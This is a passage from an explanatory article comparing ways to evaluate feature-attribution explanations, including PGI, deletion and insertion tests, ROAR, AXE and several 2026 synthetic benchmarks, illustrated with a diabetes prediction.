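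| Tag and shape | −0.16 | −0.50 | −1.16 |

With a retrained evaluator, the tag scores no higher than an empty explanation, and the penalty for each feature makes the shape alone the best choice. The tag scores even lower with the original evaluator, which still makes confident predictions from the tag even though it is now wrong half the time.

This argument rests on invented figures, not an experiment. It suggests that knowing a signal's form makes it possible to build data in which the signal no longer predicts the label, which no encoding detector can do. Someone who can describe the tag can erase it or paste it in by coin toss, but without a description there is only the original data, on which the tag scores best. Balancing also handles only one known signal at a time, so a colour cast from a particular camera could still predict the label in the tag's place.

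Even the corrected ranking describes the data, not any particular model. To study a model, the evaluator has to predict that model's output instead of the true label. If the evaluator assigns the tag to images at random and the tag still predicts the model's output, the model relies on the tag.

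## Ranking rival explanations of a diabetes prediction

Developers often have a finished model and a prediction to explain, but no planted signal to look for. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A neural network trained on eight measurements per person from the Pima Indians dataset predicts that a patient has diabetes, and four attribution methods (the gradient, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients) explain the prediction. SHAP and integrated gradients both give the patient's glucose level a positive score, meaning that it counts towards diabetes. But SHAP gives body mass index (BMI) a negative score, while integrated gradients gives it a positive one.

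These two scores may not contradict each other. Suppose the network were linear, its output rose by 0.02 for each point of BMI, the average BMI was 32 and this patient's was 27. SHAP, which compares the patient with the average, would give BMI a score of $0.02 \times (27 - 32) = -0.1$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give it $0.02 \times 27 = 0.54$, because it compares the patient with one whose BMI is zero, which is impossible. Real networks are not linear, so some of the disagreement may be error, and the developer needs a way to check whether it is.

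One option is to ask a doctor. High BMI is a well-known risk factor, so the doctor would probably prefer the explanation that gives it a positive score, but this preference measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Even a faithful explanation may not help people understand the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites studies in which some explanations helped people predict a model's output, while others made no difference or were associated with worse predictions.

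### Changing the top-ranked features

A common alternative is to change the features that an explanation ranks highest and record how far the output moves. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for attribution methods on tables of data, include two such measures. Let $S$ be the $k$ highest-ranked features and $\bar{S}$ the rest, and let $x'_S$ be a copy of the input with random noise added to the features in $S$. The prediction gaps on important features (PGI) and unimportant features (PGU) are

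$$
\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x'_S)\big|, \qquad \text{PGU} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x'_{\bar{S}})\big|
$$

A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Deletion tests remove features instead of adding noise. If $x^{(l)}$ is the input without its $l$ top-ranked features, out of $L$ in total, the deletion score is

$$
\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(l)})\big]
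$$

which is high if the output falls quickly.

PGI depends on the amount of noise. Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 if $x_1$ is above zero and ignores $x_2$. The data form four clusters, centred on the points where each feature is 2 or −2. At the point (2, 2), the correct explanation ranks $x_1$ first. An explanation that ranks $x_2$ first has a PGI of zero, because noise in $x_2$ never changes the output. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in $x_1$ changes the output only about once in 30,000 tries, so the correct explanation also scores almost zero. With a standard deviation of 2, the output changes 16 per cent of the time, but many of the altered points fall between the clusters, where there are no real data. The score then partly reflects how the model handles unfamiliar inputs, as with missingness bias in photographs. The example is unfavourable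 to PGI, though, because a model that outputs a probability would usually respond to smaller amounts of noise.

Deleting single features also fails when either of two features is enough for the prediction, like the dog and the bamboo behind it in the earlier example. Suppose a model predicts diabetes if either of two blood-sugar tests is high, $f = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$, and ignores a third feature, $x_3$. When both tests are high, deleting any one of the three features leaves the output at 1.

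Deleting features cumulatively solves part of the problem. The table also includes the insertion test, which starts from an empty input, adds features in order of rank, and averages the remaining difference from the original output, so a lower score is better.

| Ranking | Output during deletion | Deletion score | Output during insertion | Insertion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 |
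| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

The correct ranking, in the top row, has the best deletion score, but putting the irrelevant feature first gives a deletion score no worse than putting it second. The top two rows have the same insertion score because $x_2$ adds nothing once $x_1$ is present.

Deletion and insertion can also rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a patient's BMI and two blood tests are all high, and the model adds 0.6 to the risk if either blood test is high and 0.4 if BMI is high. Deleting BMI lowers the output by 0.4, but deleting one blood test does not lower it, because the other is still high. Inserting one blood test alone gives an output of 0.6, while inserting BMI alone gives 0.4. Deletion therefore ranks BMI above a single blood test as an explanation, while insertion ranks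 it below.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three popular measures conflict in this way. They argue that requiring an explanation to be faithful does not settle what it claims. It may claim that the prediction depends on the named features, that those features are enough to produce it, or that the scores predict how the output responds to a change. The developer has to pick the measure that fits the claim. For example, US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Official guidance suggests, among other methods, comparing the applicant with the average applicant or with those who only just passed. This guidance gives a lender grounds for choosing a baseline, which a purely mathematical test cannot provide. The argument works well for the blood tests and BMI, where both answers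 are right, but it does not justify using a measure that misses a real effect because the noise is too small.

### Removing features and retraining

ROAR (remove and retrain) deals with unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on the altered data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced ROAR, ranked the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, replaced the top share with an uninformative value, and trained a new network of the same design. It repeated this five times for each attribution method and share of pixels. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels carried information that the rest did not.

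The explanation may still be right if accuracy holds up after retraining. Suppose the two blood tests always agree and the original model uses only the first. An explanation that names the first test is correct, but a model retrained without the first can use the second and lose no accuracy. The 2018 paper acknowledges this problem, and it also acknowledges that the retrained network is not the one the explanation described.

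Such redundancy may explain a result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). On CIFAR-10, networks retrained without the pixels chosen by DeepSHAP, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation were as accurate as the original until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, did much better, and the researchers' own method matched it after they smoothed its maps. Removing a whole region leaves fewer neighbouring pixels that a network can use to recover the missing ones, so ROAR probably favours smooth maps as well as accurate ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise warns that the structure of the data partly determines the scores, whatever the quality of the model or the explanation. The pattern of missing pixels can also reveal the label, the problem EVAL-X was designed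 to avoid.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that ROAR measures which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not to any specific prediction. ROAR therefore could not settle the dispute over one patient's BMI.

### Predicting the output from similar patients

Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for judging explanations:

- **Local contextualisation.** The measure should not always prefer the same explanation when the input changes.
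- **Model relativism.** It should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes.
- **On-manifold evaluation.** The score should not depend on what the model does with unrealistic inputs.

PGI and PGU violate the on-manifold principle. The researchers' own measure, AXE, uses only real data and works as follows:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores in the explanation of one patient's prediction.
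2. Ignore all the other features in the dataset.
3. Find the $k$ patients whose values for the chosen features are closest to this patient's.
4. Use the model's predictions for those neighbours to guess its prediction for this patient.
5. Repeat for every patient, each with their own top features, and report how often the guess is right.

AXE's target is the model's prediction, not whether the patient has diabetes. In the example with four clusters, neighbours chosen by $x_1$ all get the same prediction as the point (2, 2), so the correct explanation, $x_1$, scores about 1. Neighbours chosen by $x_2$ are split evenly between the two predictions, so the incorrect explanation, $x_2$, scores about 0.5. This held for every number of neighbours from 1 to 10,000.

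For the diabetes prediction, with four features and five neighbours, AXE gave the gradient 0.4, LIME 0.6, integrated gradients 0.8 and SHAP 1.0. Rawal and colleagues conclude that SHAP is the most useful of the four for predicting the model's behaviour. But the scores look like shares of the five neighbours, in which case the best and worst explanations differ by three patients. AXE also ignores signs, so SHAP's explanation would still score 1.0 if every sign were reversed. Its lead is therefore no evidence about whether BMI counts for or against diabetes.

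A more serious limitation, which AXE shares with observational Shapley values, is that it can give a high score to an explanation that names a timestamp the model ignores, if timestamps and tumours nearly always occur together. Finding out which of the two the model uses requires querying it on inputs that contain one without the other, and these may be the unrealistic inputs that the on-manifold principle excludes.

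Rawal and colleagues also tested whether AXE could expose explanations that hide discrimination. They used ten models, based on lending and criminal-justice data, that made decisions by sex or race but led LIME or SHAP to name a harmless feature instead. AXE scored explanations that named the protected attribute between 0.955 and 1.000 and those that named the harmless feature between 0.68 and 0.77, so it ranked them correctly for all ten models. PGI did so for seven and PGU for three.

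This is strong evidence that PGI and PGU are unreliable on models designed to mislead similar methods. However, the test suited AXE because a single attribute determined almost every decision, so its value was enough to recover those decisions. A model that used race would be harder to expose if the explanation named a close proxy, such as a postcode.

Rawal and colleagues also found that random explanations scored surprisingly well on PGI and PGU. Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite, at least for logistic regression. On home-equity loan data, random explanations had a PGI of 0.039, compared with 0.045 for SHAP and 0.076 for the gradient and LIME, and they also came last on PGU. PGI can therefore be used to identify bad explanations in some settings.

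### Whether a fixed answer key is a mistake

For linear models, benchmarks such as *OpenXAI* use the model's coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction. Rawal and colleagues object that this rewards methods for giving every person the same explanation. On the loan data, the gradient's ranking had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the benchmark's, because the gradient of a linear model is its coefficients. SHAP's correlation was only 0.29, but its explanations are supposed to vary, since they measure each applicant's distance from the average. Gradient times input would also be marked wrong in the earlier example of the investor, even though it correctly shows which investment accounts for most of the capital.

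They also object that such scores can stay the same when the model changes. For two models with coefficients of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.98), measures that check only ranks and signs give any explanation the same score, although the second feature is almost irrelevant in one model and nearly as important as the first feature in the other. An answer key can avoid this problem if the measure also compares the sizes of the importance scores. AXE also discards these sizes once it has chosen the top features.

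A key based on how the labels arose has a different fault, because an accurate model may rely on features that only correlate with the ones that determine the label. To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues generate data in which all features are independent within well-separated clusters and different features determine the label in each cluster. They prove that any accurate model must then follow the intended rule. This makes the data less realistic, because glucose, BMI and blood pressure are not independent in real patients.

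The objection to answer keys is therefore strongest when the key does not depend on the input or the model. It does not apply to Zhou and colleagues' reassigned labels, where the model's accuracy shows that it must use the watermark. Such experiments directly test whether an explanation identifies something the model uses. PGI, ROAR and AXE each test for a consequence that should follow from a correct explanation, but an explanation can fail these tests for reasons other than being wrong.

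### When ground truth and perturbation disagree

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compared the two approaches on artificial time series of 150 steps. Each series was random noise plus one pattern at a random position: a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend. In four of the eight datasets, the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long (60 steps instead of 30). The researchers trained two kinds of network, ResNet and InceptionTime, and explained the networks' predictions with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

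The ground-truth measure checks whether the highest attributions fall on the pattern. If $A$ is the area under the precision-recall curve and $q$ is the share of the series that the pattern covers, the score is

$$
\frac{A - q}{1 - q}
$$

so that random attributions score about zero. The perturbation measure replaces steps with zeros or noise, once from the most important step down and once from the least important up. With $p_i$ as the network's confidence after $i$ replacements, the degradation score is

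$$
\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_i^{\text{least first}} - p_i^{\text{most first}}\big)
$$

Explanations were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets by the ground-truth measure, but better for class 0 in six by the perturbation measure. For individual series, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged between −0.18 and 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. A researcher with only perturbation scores would usually have been wrong about which class's explanations located the pattern better.

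This does not establish which measure describes the networks better. As Baer and colleagues acknowledge, a network may detect a raised level from the step at its edge, and a correct explanation would then miss most of the pattern. The perturbation scores are also open to doubt, because every training series contained a pattern and the networks never learned what to output when there was none. If a network happens to predict class 1 for a series without a pattern, deleting the pattern will lower its confidence in class 0 but not in class 1, however good the explanations are. The detailed results are consistent with this, since the preference for class 0 came mostly from ResNet, while InceptionTime showed no consistent preference.

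### Explanations built to score well

If a formula defines how good an explanation is, a computer can search for the explanation that scores highest. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, did this for the difference between the deletion score and the insertion gap. Their search builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On film reviews classified by RoBERTa, the search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.218 for the gradient. Keeping only one partial ranking scored 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds per review, compared with 4.75 for LIME.

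Zhou and Shah found little sign that such explanations exploit the formula without describing the model. Their explanations did well on most other perturbation measures, and their scores fell only slightly faster than those of other methods when random noise altered the rankings.

The search did less well when the researchers assigned labels at random and planted a sentence that matched each label. It found 67 per cent of the planted words, compared with 72 per cent for LIME and 70 per cent for the gradient, which had come last among the real methods on the target measure. When they planted sentences for only one of the labels, the search did best, with 92 per cent. Its advantage depended on whether the planted rule resembled the deletion and insertion that it had optimised. An explainer cannot search for the right answer in such a test because it has no access to the list of planted words.

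AXE is vulnerable to the same kind of search. There are only 70 ways to choose four of the eight diabetes measurements, so a developer could try them all and report a set whose neighbours agree with the network's prediction.

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) take the idea further in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*. They define a measure of whether the highlighted parts of an image are sufficient and necessary for a prediction, then train an explainer on an approximation of it. This is a legitimate way to design explanations, but it means a high score on the measure is no longer independent evidence that the explainer works. They also argue that their measure matches human intuition better than earlier ones, which again concerns plausibility.

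### Synthetic benchmarks from 2026

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored nine attribution methods against their answer key, the measured effect of removing or changing each component. Their images are silhouettes of computer-drawn birds with removable parts such as wings and tails. To make time series, they traced each outline and recorded its distance from the centre. Their tables have three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The results below, for five of the nine methods, give the similarity to the key, where 1 is perfect:

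| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |

RISE estimates importance by hiding random parts of the input. The answer key for tabular data favors the gradient, so the gradient's near-perfect score there is less impressive than it looks. The key measures the effect of lowering each feature by one step of 0.01, which is almost exactly the gradient multiplied by 0.01. A key built by resetting each feature to its average would have been closer to what SHAP measures.

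The ranking also depends on the measure used to compare an explanation with the key. On the silhouettes, LIME's explanations are the least similar to the key, but LIME has the highest score, 0.93, on a measure of how well an explanation separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. The gradient scores 0.50, no better than chance. LIME does well because it scores whole segments of the image and so gives the empty background little importance, but it often fails to identify which part of the bird mattered.

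In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of models that answer questions about pictures, such as whether a grid of coloured shapes contains a red circle to the left of a blue pentagon. They trained two models of the same design. The first model's training pictures included red circles in the wrong places, so it had to check positions. In the second model's training pictures, every red circle was in the right place, so it could look only for red circles. This shortcut model answered every question correctly on pictures like those it was trained on, but only 49 per cent on pictures like the first model's. On questions with two position requirements, it answered 8 per cent correctly.

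The explanations hardly reflected this difference. MultiViz, which uses gradients, placed about 44 per cent of its attribution on the relevant objects for both models. MultiSHAP, which uses Shapley values, placed 62 per cent there for the model that checked positions and 69 per cent for the shortcut model. EMAP and InterSHAP estimate how much a prediction depends on combining the picture with the question. Belsare and colleagues expected this dependence to rise as questions added position requirements. For the model that checked positions, however, EMAP's estimate fell from 0.82 to 0.67 and InterSHAP's from 0.92 to 0.63.

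The answer key may cause some of these apparent failures. The shortcut model also has to find the red circles, so a correct explanation of it would overlap with much of the key. Belsare and colleagues count attribution on red circles in the wrong places as an error because, they argue, changing those circles cannot affect the answer. But moving one to the left of the pentagon could change the answer, and a model that checks positions has to examine each red circle before ruling it out.

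There is little reason to expect the rankings from such benchmarks to hold on natural data. They do not even hold across the artificial datasets of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, where LIME came last of six methods on tables but second of five on time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe their benchmark as a complement to tests on real applications. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), the method of that name gave less attribution to irrelevant features than its rivals in every artificial dataset, but on real tables all the methods' ROAR scores were within about 1.7 per cent of one another. That comparison is indirect, because ROAR measures overall importance and not the quality of single explanations. A clear failure on a simple artificial task is more informative than a ranking, because it shows a developer what kind of mistake to check for.

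A developer could test the methods in conditions closer to those of the diabetes network by planting a signal in the diabetes records, such as a clinic code that determines reassigned labels, and seeing which methods find it. The data would be mostly natural, but the developer would have to train a new network. To resolve the conflicting BMI scores, the developer can query the original network directly, raising and lowering the patient's BMI within the range of similar patients. If the predicted risk rises with BMI throughout that range and the patient's BMI is below average, the negative score from SHAP and the positive score from integrated gradients may both be correct.
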